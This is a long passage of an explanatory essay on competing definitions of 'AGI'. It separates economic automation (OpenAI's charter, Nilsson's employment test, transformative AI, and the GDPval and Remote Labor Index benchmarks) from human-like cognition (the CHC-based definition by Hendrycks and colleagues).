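# Separating economic automation from human-like cognition: alternatives to the single label "AGI"

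## How "AGI" came to name two different goals

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the usual name for artificial intelligence with abilities about as broad as a person's, unlike a program that only plays chess or only filters spam. Several of the largest AI companies say they aim to build it. There is no agreed definition, but most definitions lean towards one of two ideas. One is *economic capability*, meaning the paid work a system could do to an acceptable standard, whether or not anyone uses it for that. The other is *human-like cognition*, meaning the range of mental abilities people have, such as reasoning, memory and learning, but not necessarily consciousness.

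Someone with an ordinary range of mental abilities can usually learn an ordinary job, so human-like cognition and the ability to do economic work rarely need separate words when we talk about people. Writers on AI therefore move easily from one idea to the other. METR's *AGI*, a short briefing from a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, opens with AI that would match people across "the vast majority of cognitive tasks", then focuses on AI that automates "the vast majority of non-physical work at an expert level". Those may turn out to be the same systems, but METR gives no argument that they are.

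### From a nanotechnology conference to a book title

The earliest known use of the term is in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a draft paper by Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland for a conference on molecular nanotechnology in November 1997. Gubrud (1997), writing about war, feared an arms race between states with machines that could build weapons, and copies of themselves, molecule by molecule. He thought advanced AI could bring on much the same race even if the nanotechnology never worked.

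Gubrud set three conditions for "advanced artificial general intelligence". Such systems would rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and be "usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that otherwise needed a human mind. The first two are qualities one might look for in a mind, but he clearly cared more about the third, which concerns usefulness as a worker. The systems did not have to copy the brain, be conscious, or have abilities their application did not need. They had to replace people in tasks such as running a mine, flying an aircraft or planning a battle. On his account, people limit production and war because they get tired, make mistakes, go home at night and sometimes refuse to fight.

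Later accounts can blur this. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper by Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), quotes Gubrud's definition without the words "industrial or military". The omission makes the definition read much more like a description of a mind.

Hardly anyone noticed Gubrud's phrase, and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, came up with it independently a few years later. Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond, with the working title "Real AI". Goertzel thought that title too provocative because narrow AI is real AI too, as he explained in MIRI's *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013). He emailed friends for suggestions, and Legg, a former employee of his, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel writes in *Who coined the term "AGI"?* that he did not love the phrase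 but found it better than the alternatives, and that he learned about Gubrud only years afterwards. He remembers the exchange happening in "2002 or so" and the book appearing in 2005, but Burnell and colleagues, who include Legg, give 2001 and 2007.

This second coinage is closer to human-like cognition. Goertzel liked the name partly because it echoed the *g* factor, the general mental ability that psychologists try to measure with IQ tests. The book described AGI without reference to paid work, as systems that have some self-understanding and self-control, can solve varied, complex problems, and can learn to solve problems that were unknown to them when they were built.

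### Work as a gauge of intelligence

Nils Nilsson, one of the early leaders of AI research, explicitly linked the two ideas in a 2005 article, where he claimed that real human-level AI would necessarily mean that "most of the tasks that humans perform for pay could be automated". He wanted to replace the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in written conversation, with an "employment test", quoted in Foresight Institute's *robo habilis*, which would measure progress towards human-level AI by the fraction of human jobs that machines can do acceptably. The sample jobs on his lecture slides include both office and manual work, such as receptionist, housekeeping cleaner, computer programmer and roofer's helper. In *The Future of Work*, Nilsson described the goal of "strong AI" as automating all the tasks that people can perform, including physical ones.

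A machine with the human range of abilities can do most paid tasks, but a machine that does most paid tasks, or a group of different machines that together do them, does not necessarily have that range. Nilsson acknowledged that one could pursue automation by building special-purpose systems, but argued for general ones that people could teach. Yet his employment test also depends on inferring machines' abilities from the jobs they can do. The number of jobs machines can do is a good guide to how close they are to human-level intelligence only if engineers find no way to automate those jobs without it.

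Twelve researchers, including Goertzel, nevertheless built Nilsson's claim into their plan for the field, *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012). They aimed for a system that could match people across "the full breadth of cognitive and intellectual abilities", and they based the steps toward it on stages of child development. They also thought human intelligence was too varied to measure in detail yet. So they adopted Nilsson's statement about paid tasks as a "pragmatic" goal on which everyone could agree, treating paid work as a convenient sign of the broad mind they wanted.

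OpenAI turned performance at work from a sign of AGI into its definition. Its charter of April 2018, which states the company's mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition drops the earlier references to the brain, learning and self-understanding. "Outperform" is stricter than Nilsson's "acceptably", while "most" leaves room for work that machines still do badly. "Highly autonomous" rules out a tool that needs a person to direct every step. The definition leaves unclear whether work means separate tasks or whole jobs, and whether it includes manual labour. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, guess that manual labour is excluded, because OpenAI closed its robotics division in 2021. The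 charter was still online with the same definition in August 2026, although heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) interprets a newer statement of principles by Sam Altman, the chief executive, as putting less weight on AGI.

Reporters still took the charter to be about minds. The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018) ran the new definition under a headline about "real intelligence" and explained it as a wish to make machines smarter than people. OpenAI has encouraged this reading. By April 2024, OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* gave the same mission in nearly the same sentence, but explained AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". A system could meet either definition without meeting the other, for example by being good at most jobs without being especially smart. OpenAI has not said which definition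 governs.

The economic sense of "AGI" is as old as the term, contrary to the popular story that business took over a scientific idea. Gubrud was writing about factories and armies in 1997, and Nilsson proposed his employment test a decade before OpenAI existed. Jasmine Sun, in *agi (disambiguation)*, an essay on jasmi.news, sees definitions drifting over the decades towards the measurable, practical and achievable. She reports two explanations: the industry has turned to selling products, or it has lowered the bar to suit the models it already has. The drift since the Goertzel and Pennachin book is real, but Sun begins the history of the term with Goertzel and Legg rather than Gubrud.

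### Tasks, breadth, use and tests

Disputes about AGI often depend on the differences between tasks, jobs and abilities. For the receptionist on Nilsson's list, booking an appointment is a *task*, a piece of work with a result that someone can check. Being the receptionist is a *job*, which combines many such tasks with responsibility for whatever else comes up. Memory is an *ability*, which the receptionist uses to recognise regular visitors and to do countless things nobody pays for. Software that books appointments has taken over one task but not the job, and it may do this by checking a calendar, without using anything much like a human ability.

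A pocket calculator beats everyone at arithmetic but is *narrow* because it can do nothing else. In *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (*Scientific American*, September 2026), George Musser contrasts it with the first large language models, programs that learn from vast amounts of text to predict the next word. They were barely articulate but *general*, since a user could set them almost any problem that fits into words. Breadth and skill are therefore separate scales. Adams and colleagues give the standard example of skill without breadth, IBM's Deep Blue, which defeated the world chess champion but could not have worked on another problem without substantial reprogramming. Complete generality is probably unattainable, and even Goertzel concedes that every real intelligence will be better at some kinds of problem than at others.

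A system's capabilities also differ from the effects it has once people can use it. A supermarket's self-service till may work perfectly but have no effect because every customer queues for the cashier. Morris and colleagues expect that AI might likewise be able to do valuable work but never do it, for legal, ethical or social reasons. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *What Will Remain for People to Do* gives an economic reason why machines would not necessarily end up doing every useful task once wages and the returns on machines had adjusted, even if they could do them all more productively than people. A machine's time also costs something, and its owner will use it where it earns most.

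Some definitions of AGI are based on its effects. METR lists two: 10% growth in world GDP, and $100 billion in profits, a figure from a reported agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI. It also mentions the related term *transformative AI*, meaning AI that changes society on the scale of the industrial revolution. A company with a middling product might reach the profit figure through a good sales force, while a much better system might miss it because regulators kept it off the market.

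The last distinction is between a definition and a test for it. A competent driver is someone who can drive safely in traffic, while the driving test is a short drive with an examiner. The short drive is enough because the examiner can assume that anyone taking the test has certain basic abilities, such as recognising a child in the road. Ernest Davis, writing for the OECD, warns that this assumption fails for AI. People designed human tests to distinguish between human beings and assumed that everyone taking them had the basic features of human intelligence, but a machine can pass without those features. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has proposed five tasks to test for AGI, including understanding a film and cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen. Morris and colleagues reply that failure might show that a system is not AGI, but success at all five would not clearly show that it is.

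### Uneven abilities and different dates

Human abilities tend to rise and fall together, which led psychologists to propose the *g* factor. People do have strong and weak subjects, but a good lawyer who could not follow a simple story would be very unusual. AI systems are much less even. They can be far better than people at some tasks and far worse at others, which is called *jaggedness*. Sun's essay gives the popular example that AI discovered new proteins before it could count the r's in "strawberry". This somewhat overstates the unevenness, because specialised programs did most of the protein work, while chatbots miscounted the letters. But single systems are uneven too. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues judged that the leading chatbots were at least as good as the median skilled adult at short essays and simple coding. They rated the same chatbots as equal to or slightly better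 than an unskilled person at most other tasks, including mathematics and getting facts right.

Because of jaggedness, a system can meet different definitions of general intelligence years apart. Suppose that general intelligence consists of ten abilities, and that nine reach the level of a typical adult in 2026 and the tenth in 2036. The system then meets a definition that requires most of the abilities in 2026, but doesn't meet one that requires all of them until 2036. The two dates coincide only if the sixth and last abilities reach that level at the same time, and the *g* factor made it natural to expect something like that.

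OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work." Burnell and colleagues set a standard closer to "all." They divide cognition into ten faculties and would credit a system with matching at least half of a sample of adults only if it scored above the median on every faculty.

Economic capability need not come first, because the level of skill matters as well as the number of abilities. OpenAI's charter requires machines to outperform people at work, and people are usually better at their own work than a typical adult would be. Morris and colleagues therefore rank OpenAI's definition as harder than Legg's, which requires a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people typically do. They place OpenAI's at about the 99th percentile of skilled adults and Legg's at about the 50th. They rank the view of Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig lower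 still. The two argued in 2023 that language models were already AGI because they were so general. Legg co-wrote the paper and shares its judgement about the ranking, but Agüera y Arcas and Norvig might not. If the ranking is roughly right, steady progress would satisfy the three definitions in turn, reaching human-like cognition before economic capability. When OpenAI suggested in September 2026 that AGI might have arrived, Musser could fairly answer that by some older definitions it came years ago and that by others AI still lacks essential faculties.

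Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, call the result an "illusion of consensus" because a shared word makes people think they share a goal. They don't object to using contested words. They think the dispute over AGI reflects a conflict of values, such as whether economic value should set the direction of research at all, and that researchers should argue about those values openly. Separate names might make that argument easier to have. They might also change very little, if people who disagree about AGI would disagree just as much about its parts, or if most human work requires the full range of human abilities, in which case Nilsson's gauge was sound.

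## AGI as the ability to do paid work

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work". This definition is harder to check than it looks, because the question of manual labour is not the only one OpenAI left open. OpenAI also didn't specify how to weigh different kinds of work when calculating "most", which humans the system must outperform, how much it may cost to run, how much supervision it may need, or which year's economy to take the list of work from.

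*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) proposes a framework for judging claims that AGI has arrived, and rates the charter's definition "partial" on all five of the framework's criteria. The definition uses the human worker as its standard of comparison, but whoever applies it must decide which occupations count and what limits to set on quality, supervision, cost and time. A small invented economy shows how much the judgment depends on those decisions.

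### Ten workers and three verdicts

Suppose an economy consists of ten people who all work the same hours, and a system can do 90% of the clerks' work, 20% of the carers' and 30% of the surgeons'.

| Occupation | Workers | Salary each | Automatable share | Automatable work, in full-time workers | Automatable wages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk | 5 | $40,000 | 90% | 4.5 | $180,000 of $200,000 |
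| Carer | 3 | $30,000 | 20% | 0.6 | $18,000 of $90,000 |
| Surgeon | 2 | $200,000 | 30% | 0.6 | $120,000 of $400,000 |
| All | 10 | | | 5.7 of 10 (57%) | $318,000 of $690,000 (46%) |

The system can do more than half of the work measured by working time (57%), but less than half measured by wages (46%). It can do none of the work if only whole occupations count, because it cannot take over all the work of a clerk, a carer or a surgeon.

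The charter's wording doesn't clearly favour any of these. "Economically valuable" suggests counting by wages, since pay is the usual measure of what work is worth to an employer. But it might only mean work that somebody will pay for, as opposed to hobbies and housework, in which case counting by hours would be just as reasonable. Counting by wages also treats every hour of a surgeon's week as equally valuable, so if the automatable 30% is mostly paperwork, the share by value is lower than 46%.

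Counting zero fully automated occupations can also mislead. The system leaves 10% of each clerk's work undone, or half a full-time job across all five clerks. Unless demand for clerical work grew, an employer could keep one clerk and dismiss the other four, even though the system had not fully automated the occupation. Still, the difference between tasks and occupations matters a great deal to forecasters. The RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of AI researchers in which the median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour.

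### Physical work, quality, price and supervision

Including or excluding physical work changes the result even more than choosing between hours and wages. Suppose that the clerks do only desk work, and that the carers' and surgeons' only desk work is the part of their jobs that the system can automate. The ten workers then do 6.2 workers' worth of desk work, and the system can do 5.7 of that. This is 92% of the desk work but 57% of all the work.

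The charter is also unclear about which humans it means. Most adults could do a clerk's job tolerably after some training, but a system that only outperformed the average adult at surgery would be useless to a hospital. The sensible comparison is with people who do the job for a living, which is how Aguilera Briones reads the charter. These people still range from someone in their first month to the best in the profession.

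The charter's definition leaves out the cost of using the system. With a working year of about 2,000 hours, the clerks earn $20 an hour, the carers $15 and the surgeons $100. If the system cost $30 for each hour of human work it replaced, employers would have a financial reason to use it only for the 30% of the surgeons' work it can do. That work makes up 6% of all working time and 17% of wages, so the system would be worth using for very little work even though its abilities had not changed.

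The charter's phrase "highly autonomous" is vague about how much human supervision a system may need. If someone had to check everything the system produced, and checking took a third of the time saved, the net saving would fall from 57% of working time to 38%, which is no longer most of it. Sarma and colleagues define AGI much as OpenAI does, but they emphasise measurable task performance over the autonomous pursuit of goals. A tool that needed a person to set every task might therefore meet their definition but not OpenAI's.

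### Which year's economy

Suppose the system takes over most of the clerks' work and all five clerks retrain as carers. The economy then has eight carers and two surgeons, and the system can do 22% of their work. The system can no longer do most of the economy's work, as it could before people started using it, even though nobody has changed the system.

Nilsson saw a version of this problem in his employment test. According to MIRI's *What is AGI?* (2013), he first required machines to be able to do the jobs people ordinarily do, and later specified that he meant the capability to automate those jobs, whether or not anyone used it. He made this change partly because many current jobs would disappear anyway, as buggy-whip making did. This separates capability from use, but a tester still needs a list of jobs, and any list reflects the jobs of its time. Nilsson's lecture slides, *Human-Level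 Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science* (2008), take their sample from America's Job Bank, a register of more than 1,500 jobs.

To run the test, MIRI suggests drawing up a standard list of economically important jobs and setting a vocational exam for each, such as the written and driving exams for an American commercial driver's licence. MIRI admits that this is a little unfair, since probably no human could pass all the exams for a long list of jobs. In a passage that the Foresight Institute quotes, however, Nilsson imagines colleagues protesting that machines will never do all those jobs, and asks what they think human-level AI means, since "humans do all of those things".

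Humans collectively do all the jobs on Nilsson's list, but no single human does. A decent paralegal might have become a decent roofer's helper, but hardly anyone could step into every job on the list tomorrow. Nilsson's test therefore compares a machine with the whole workforce, which is a much higher standard than matching one person. MIRI answers that many skilled people could pass nearly all the exams if they had a lifetime to train for each, and that a machine with a near-perfect memory and no need for sleep should be able to train itself much faster. This assumes that the machine can learn the jobs itself, without engineers preparing it for each one separately.

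Togelius (2025), in *Stop talking about AGI, it's lazy and misleading*, tries to supply most of the missing details before arguing that the whole approach fails. His "economic definition", the most defensible meaning of AGI he can think of, requires a system that can do a large majority of economically important tasks, say 90%, excluding those that involve directly handling the physical world. The system must need very little instruction, perhaps one prompt or one example, and compete with an average human professional on speed, cost and quality.

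Togelius thinks the reference to economic importance cannot be repaired. Monks once made a living by copying manuscripts, and typesetters by setting type. Machines took over that work, and people found other paid work. He says the economic definition, taken literally, implies that civilisation has reached AGI several times. In *The Economics of Transformative AI*, a draft research agenda, Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal make the same point about the investor Vinod Khosla's proposed threshold, which is AI that can do 80% of the tasks in 80% of jobs. They think we have probably already automated more than 80% of the tasks that people did in 1800.

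Togelius rejects two obvious repairs to this definition. The first is to fix the list of tasks at a date, such as January 2025, but then AGI would mean something different the next year, which he finds too short-lived for such a grand concept. The second is to require the system to do every task that will ever become valuable, but then we would have to wait decades to find out whether it had succeeded.

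He is right about the second repair, but the first seems better than he thinks. Statisticians who measure inflation have a similar problem, because people keep changing what they buy. They price a fixed basket of goods and replace the basket from time to time, and inflation is still a meaningful measure. "Able to do 90% of the non-physical tasks people did for pay in January 2025" is a clear enough target for a forecast. Calling that AGI may be disappointing, but this objection applies only to the label.

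### Transformative AI

Holden Karnofsky avoided some of these difficulties by defining a term by AI's consequences. He introduced *transformative AI* for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy to mean AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. He wanted a more inclusive term than AGI (Karnofsky 2016, *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*). A system that greatly accelerated a few areas of science could qualify even if it couldn't do a clerk's job and lacked consciousness, emotions and many other things that people have.

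In *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, Muehlhauser says that people who hear the definition tend to imagine something much too small. He charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history and found that the change after the industrial revolution was much larger than the changes around the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars. It was also much larger than what most people mean by a "fourth industrial revolution".

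The threshold is enormous, but that doesn't tell us when something has crossed it. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) objects that it is far from obvious what it would mean for advances in AI to bring about change comparable to the industrial revolution. The paper raises a similar problem with a rival definition based on "economically useful work", because it is unclear exactly what counts. Brynjolfsson and colleagues mention a threshold of 30% annual growth in real output, roughly ten times the industrial-age average, but they doubt that any single indicator would mark a sharp boundary.

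Karnofsky saw that his definition left much to judgement, so he added a more detailed one with three alternative conditions. AI would qualify if it could do, unaided, everything human scientists do in developing a technology that went on to drive such a transition, or if it was itself the main driver, for instance as surveillance or autonomous weapons. The third condition concerns ordinary work and is more specific than OpenAI's charter. It requires systems that can perform, unaided and at a cost similar to employing people, the tasks that accounted for a majority of full-time jobs worldwide in 2016, "and/or over 50% of total world wages".

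People usually describe transformative AI as advanced AI defined by its effects, but Karnofsky's detailed definition tests ability. A system that could do most of the work of 2016 would meet that definition even if regulators banned it the next day, but it would not meet his rough definition, which depends on the system's effects. Karnofsky acknowledges that neither definition strictly implies the other, and claims only that anything meeting the detailed one would quite likely meet the rough one.

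In the ten-worker economy, the system that can do 57% of the work by time and 46% by wages would arguably meet Karnofsky's condition, because "and/or" lets it qualify on either measure. Whether it was transformative in the original sense would depend on what happened to the economy after people began to use it. Sarma and colleagues similarly separate technical capability, deployment and the transformation of society, and think that confusing the three explains some, but not all, of the disagreement about dates.

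| Definition | Work that counts | How much of it | Standard | Cost | Supervision | Year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Not stated | "Most", by no stated weight | Outperforms humans | Not stated | "Highly autonomous" | Not stated |
| Nilsson's employment test | All paid jobs, including physical ones | A fraction of jobs, with no threshold | Acceptable | Not stated | Could automate the job completely | Date of the job list |
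| Togelius's economic definition | Non-physical tasks | About 90% of tasks | Average professional | Competitive with a professional | Minimal instruction | The current year, whenever that is |
| Karnofsky's condition on work | Full-time jobs worldwide | A majority of jobs, and/or over half of wages | Able to perform the tasks | Similar to employing people | Unaided | 2016 |

### GDPval

A researcher who wants to measure economic capability has to choose values for all these parameters, even if the definition doesn't specify them. OpenAI's own attempt, a benchmark called GDPval, compares the files that AI models and experienced professionals produce for the same assignment.

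*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) started from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of American GDP. Within each sector, it selected the mainly digital occupations that earn the most in total wages. It used a language model, GPT-4o, to classify every task listed for each occupation in O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database, and kept an occupation if at least 60% of its tasks were digital, weighted by relevance, importance and frequency. This left 44 occupations that together earn about $3 trillion a year. Of the ten workers, clerks would probably qualify and carers would not.

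Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. Each task has a request, usually with reference files, and a finished product such as a spreadsheet, a slide deck or a design drawing. An expert needs about seven hours for the average task and several weeks for the longest.

The main results come from a subset of 220 tasks, five for each occupation. Other experts in the same occupation read the request and ranked two or more unlabeled finished products. Each comparison took over an hour on average. Each model attempted every task three times, and three graders judged each attempt. The score is the share of comparisons in which the grader judged the model's work to be at least as good as the human expert's.

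In October 2025, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 scored highest, at 47.6%. It did particularly well on layout and appearance, while OpenAI's GPT-5 was better at following instructions and calculating correctly. The scores of OpenAI's successive models had risen roughly linearly.

The 47.6% score covers only some of the work in those occupations, so it does not mean that AI could do nearly half of the total. Patwardhan and colleagues left out manual work and tasks that need extensive tacit knowledge, personal data, proprietary software or communication with other people. They also gave the models all the context they needed at the start, while much of the effort in a real job goes into finding out what the task is. The models did worse when they were given less context.

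The score also doesn't show how badly a model loses. A report that is slightly duller than the expert's counts the same as one with invented figures, though an employer could still use the dull report and might get sued over the invented figures. Gemini and Grok often failed to provide a promised file. A far less serious flaw, stray black squares, appeared in over half of the PDFs that GPT-5 produced and disappeared entirely when the researchers told the model to check its work more carefully. That prompt, together with other changes to the software around the model, raised GPT-5's score by about five percentage points, so GDPval partly measured how well someone had set the model up.

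The human judgements are noisy too. Two experts agreed on which product was better only 71% of the time, perhaps because the choice is partly a matter of taste. The grading also wasn't fully blind, since some models have recognisable styles and Grok's responses sometimes included its name.

GDPval is nevertheless a reasonable measure of what a professional could get out of a model. Patwardhan and colleagues estimated that experts could save time and money, compared with working without AI, by asking a model for a draft, checking it, trying again if it was poor, and doing the job themselves if nothing worked. But if an expert has to check every draft, the model does not seem to be "highly autonomous" in OpenAI's sense.

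### The Remote Labor Index

AI did much worse on a measure that the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI published in the same month. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI agents could complete whole freelance projects to a standard a client would accept. The best agent completed 2.5% of them.

The researchers found most of the projects by hiring freelancers on Upwork, an online marketplace, and buying samples of their past work. The final set has 240 projects, each with the original brief, the input files and the product a professional delivered. They cover 23 of Upwork's 64 categories, including game development, product design, architecture, video and data analysis. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200, but a few long ones raise the averages to 28.9 hours and $633. The researchers keep 230 of the projects private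 so that models can't learn the answers in training.

The agents received the brief and the files, and trained evaluators compared their results with the human product by hand. An agent passed only if its work satisfied the brief as well as the professional's did and a reasonable client would have accepted it. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists, but found that a design could meet every item and still fall short of professional standards, so they used an overall judgement instead. The evaluators agreed with one another more than 94% of the time. High agreement is easier to reach when nearly everything fails, so this doesn't show that their method is more reliable than GDPval's.

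A pass rate near zero makes it hard to see progress, so the researchers also asked evaluators which of two agents came closer to finishing a project. They turned the answers into Elo scores, the ratings used in chess. Newer agents scored steadily higher, even though nearly all of them still failed nearly all of the projects.

Two other measures address the choice of weights directly. "Dollars earned" adds up what people charged for the projects an agent completed, so a $10,000 project counts fifty times as much as a $200 one. "Autoflation" is the percentage by which AI lowers the cost of a set of projects, if buyers always use the cheapest method that works. Suppose an agent could do a $200 project for $20 but failed at a $600 one. The cost of the pair would fall from $800 to $620, an autoflation of 22.5%. Autoflation includes the price of running the AI and holds the set of projects fixed.

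### Why the two scores are so far apart

The two teams tested models of about the same generation, and both compared the results with what a professional had produced. The difference between 47.6% and 2.5% must therefore come mainly from the work they chose and what they counted as success.

Length probably doesn't explain very much of the difference by itself, even though a longer project has more places to go wrong. Half of the freelance projects took people less than 11.5 hours, which is under two GDPval tasks of average length. If each of these shorter projects were like two GDPval tasks in a row, an agent with a 47.6% chance of succeeding at each task would complete both about 23% of the time. Even if it failed at every longer project, its overall score would be about 11%, several times the best agent's actual score. This calculation assumes that success at one task doesn't affect the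 chance of success at the other. If it made success at the other more likely, the expected score would be higher still.

So the kind of work must matter a lot. Mazeika and colleagues say that GDPval concentrates on activities that many professions share, such as writing, web searches and administration, which models already do relatively well. That description seems to understate GDPval's range a little, since the benchmark includes design files, video and audio. But the freelance projects involve much more design, animation and audio-visual production, where a client can often notice a mistake immediately.

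The two benchmarks also define success differently. A GDPval grader chooses the better of two files, and the score counts how often the model wins or ties. The freelance evaluators were stricter, and did not count work that matched the professional's unless a client would also accept it. The first measure matters more to someone who wants help with a draft, and the second to someone who wants to hand over a commission and pay on delivery. Mazeika and colleagues draw roughly this distinction when they say that GDPval indicates how far AI could assist workers, while their index measures the automation of entire projects.

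One score is based on digital occupations with high total wages in large American sectors, and the other on work from a freelance marketplace. Both leave out physical work and work that requires dealing with other people along the way. Dealing with people is a large part of many office jobs, including the receptionist's. Neither score therefore measures the share of economically valuable work that OpenAI's charter refers to.

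### Time horizons

The October 2025 scores are also old by the standards of this field. METR's measurements of the length of tasks that AI can complete give one indication of how old. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to AI models. A model's *50% time horizon* is the task length, measured by how long people take, at which the model succeeds half the time.

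METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put this at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. By May 2026, METR's chart put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. A correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%, so the exact figures need some caution. Still, the figure has risen more than fourfold since GPT-5, and models are probably closer to completing freelance projects than they were in 2025.

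An advantage of a time horizon is that it has no maximum score, but measuring longer horizons requires longer tasks. METR warned in May that measurements above 16 hours, or two working days, were unreliable with its current set of tasks. Sarma and colleagues suggest that governments should rethink their assumptions about timing once AI can complete several-week software projects on its own, but METR's tasks can't show whether that has happened.

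More fundamentally, a time horizon doesn't measure what share of paid work a system can do. A clerk's day might consist of a hundred five-minute tasks, all well within GPT-5's time horizon, but some of them might require phoning an angry supplier or walking to the filing cabinet. A 50% success rate is also of little use to an employer who doesn't know how serious the failures are. An unreliable system can still save a lot of labour if its mistakes are easy to spot, but it will save very little if a mistake could bring down a bridge, because an engineer has to redo all the calculations to be sure.

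### Whether market value belongs in a definition of intelligence

The main objection to all of these economic definitions is that market value is not a property of a mind. Aguilera Briones points out that a system can displace workers because it is cheap and easy to copy, without matching human cognition, and that it can also match human cognition in areas where nobody pays for the work. Automated phone menus replaced many receptionists, though they understood very little. Keeping up a friendship takes a good deal of intelligence, but there is no labour market for it.

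In the ten-worker example, if the surgeons' pay fell by half, the share of work the system could do, measured by wages, would rise from 46% to 53%. The system would then count as able to do "most economically valuable work" only because surgeons earned less, and general intelligence should not depend on a change in pay.

This is a good argument against using economic capability to measure minds, but labour policy needs a measure very close to it. A government planning retraining schemes or unemployment insurance wants to know which paid tasks machines will be able to do, how well and at what price. It has little use for a score on memory or abstract reasoning unless someone can show how the score translates into jobs. Davis doubts that they can. He argues that new technology often changes the whole process instead of replacing a person within it, so measuring AI against human abilities "may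 be entirely irrelevant" to predicting how far it will replace workers. Aguilera Briones also accepts that a definition based on market effects may suit labour forecasts, as long as nobody presents it as a measurement of cognition.

Governments should watch wages and employment, but Patwardhan and colleagues note that these figures lag behind the technology. Electricity and computers took years or decades to spread through the economy, because firms had to change their procedures and governments had to change their rules. A test of what AI could do gives earlier warning, even if it can't show how quickly people will start to use AI.

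*AGI Is an Economic Term, Not a Computer Science Term*, a post by the physicist who writes the blog 4 gravitons, goes further and argues that the economic sense of AGI is the only coherent one left. It responds to the philosopher Shannon Vallor, who compared general intelligence to phlogiston, the substance that chemists once believed explained fire. The post largely agrees with her about the science, since intelligence consists of many separate capabilities, but it compares AGI to a word processor. "Word processing" is not a natural kind either, and people still write for a living, yet everyone knows what a word processor is, and it changed secretarial work enormously. AGI in this sense would be a product that covers enough intellectual tasks for people to use it instead of hiring someone.

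The comparison works better for AGI as a product than for AGI as a threshold. Nobody needed to know when machines became able to do most word processing, and a labour ministry doesn't obviously need to know when AI can do most work. It would learn more from estimates for each occupation that include the price and the amount of supervision. In the economy of ten, the clerks need help when the system can do 90% of their work, whether the total for everyone is 57% or 46%.

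## AGI as matching the range of human mental abilities

In October 2025, the same month the Remote Labor Index appeared, a group led by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety published a definition of AGI that deliberately leaves out work. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines it as AI that at least equals a well-educated adult in "cognitive versatility and proficiency", meaning the breadth and depth of their abilities. The group includes the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and Mantas Mazeika, the lead author of the Remote Labor Index, and it says that its score does not directly predict automation.

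This definition compares a machine with a single well-educated adult, whereas Nilsson's employment test in effect compared it with the whole workforce. Such an adult may not know how to draft a will or fit a boiler, so an AGI in this sense need not know either. Hendrycks and colleagues also exclude motor skills and the sense of touch, because they want to measure the mind rather than the body.

### How psychologists arrived at the abilities

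The list of abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, named after the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll. Hendrycks and colleagues call it the most empirically validated model of human intelligence. One of them, Kevin McGrew, has done much to develop the theory, so they are not entirely neutral, but nearly all the major IQ tests now follow it.

CHC rests on about a century of *factor analysis*, a statistical method for finding a few abilities behind many test scores. Suppose a thousand adults take tests of vocabulary, general knowledge, rotating shapes in the mind and solving mazes. Scores on the two verbal tests correlate at 0.7, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relationship. The two spatial tests also correlate at 0.7, but each verbal test correlates with each spatial test at only 0.4. The simplest explanation is that the four tests measure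 two abilities, one verbal and one spatial.

The verbal and spatial test scores correlate at 0.4, but no test measures an ability perfectly, so the abilities must be more closely related than the scores. In this example, their correlation is 0.4 divided by 0.7, or about 0.57. People with good verbal ability therefore tend to have good spatial ability, which psychologists attribute to the *g* factor. With hundreds of tests, the same reasoning produces the three layers that *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) describes: the *g* factor at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory in the middle, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom.

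Factor analysis can only detect abilities in which people differ. If everyone tested were equally good at recognising a child in the road, they would all get the same score, and the scores wouldn't correlate with anything. CHC therefore describes how people differ, and may not cover everything a mind needs.

### How a system earns points

Hendrycks and colleagues adapt the broad abilities in the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory of intelligence into a list of ten, each worth 10% of an "AGI score". They divide each of the ten into narrower abilities worth a few percentage points each, and set a pass mark for many of these.

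Some of the pass marks come from school exams. A system earns both points for science if it gets the top grade on two of the Advanced Placement exams in physics, chemistry and biology, which American students take before university. Other tests come from psychology. In Raven's Progressive Matrices, the system completes a pattern with a missing piece. It earns no points if it scores below the median person, one point between the median and the 90th percentile, and two points above that. It takes the test once with the puzzles in pictures and once with them in words, and the researchers keep the puzzles private.

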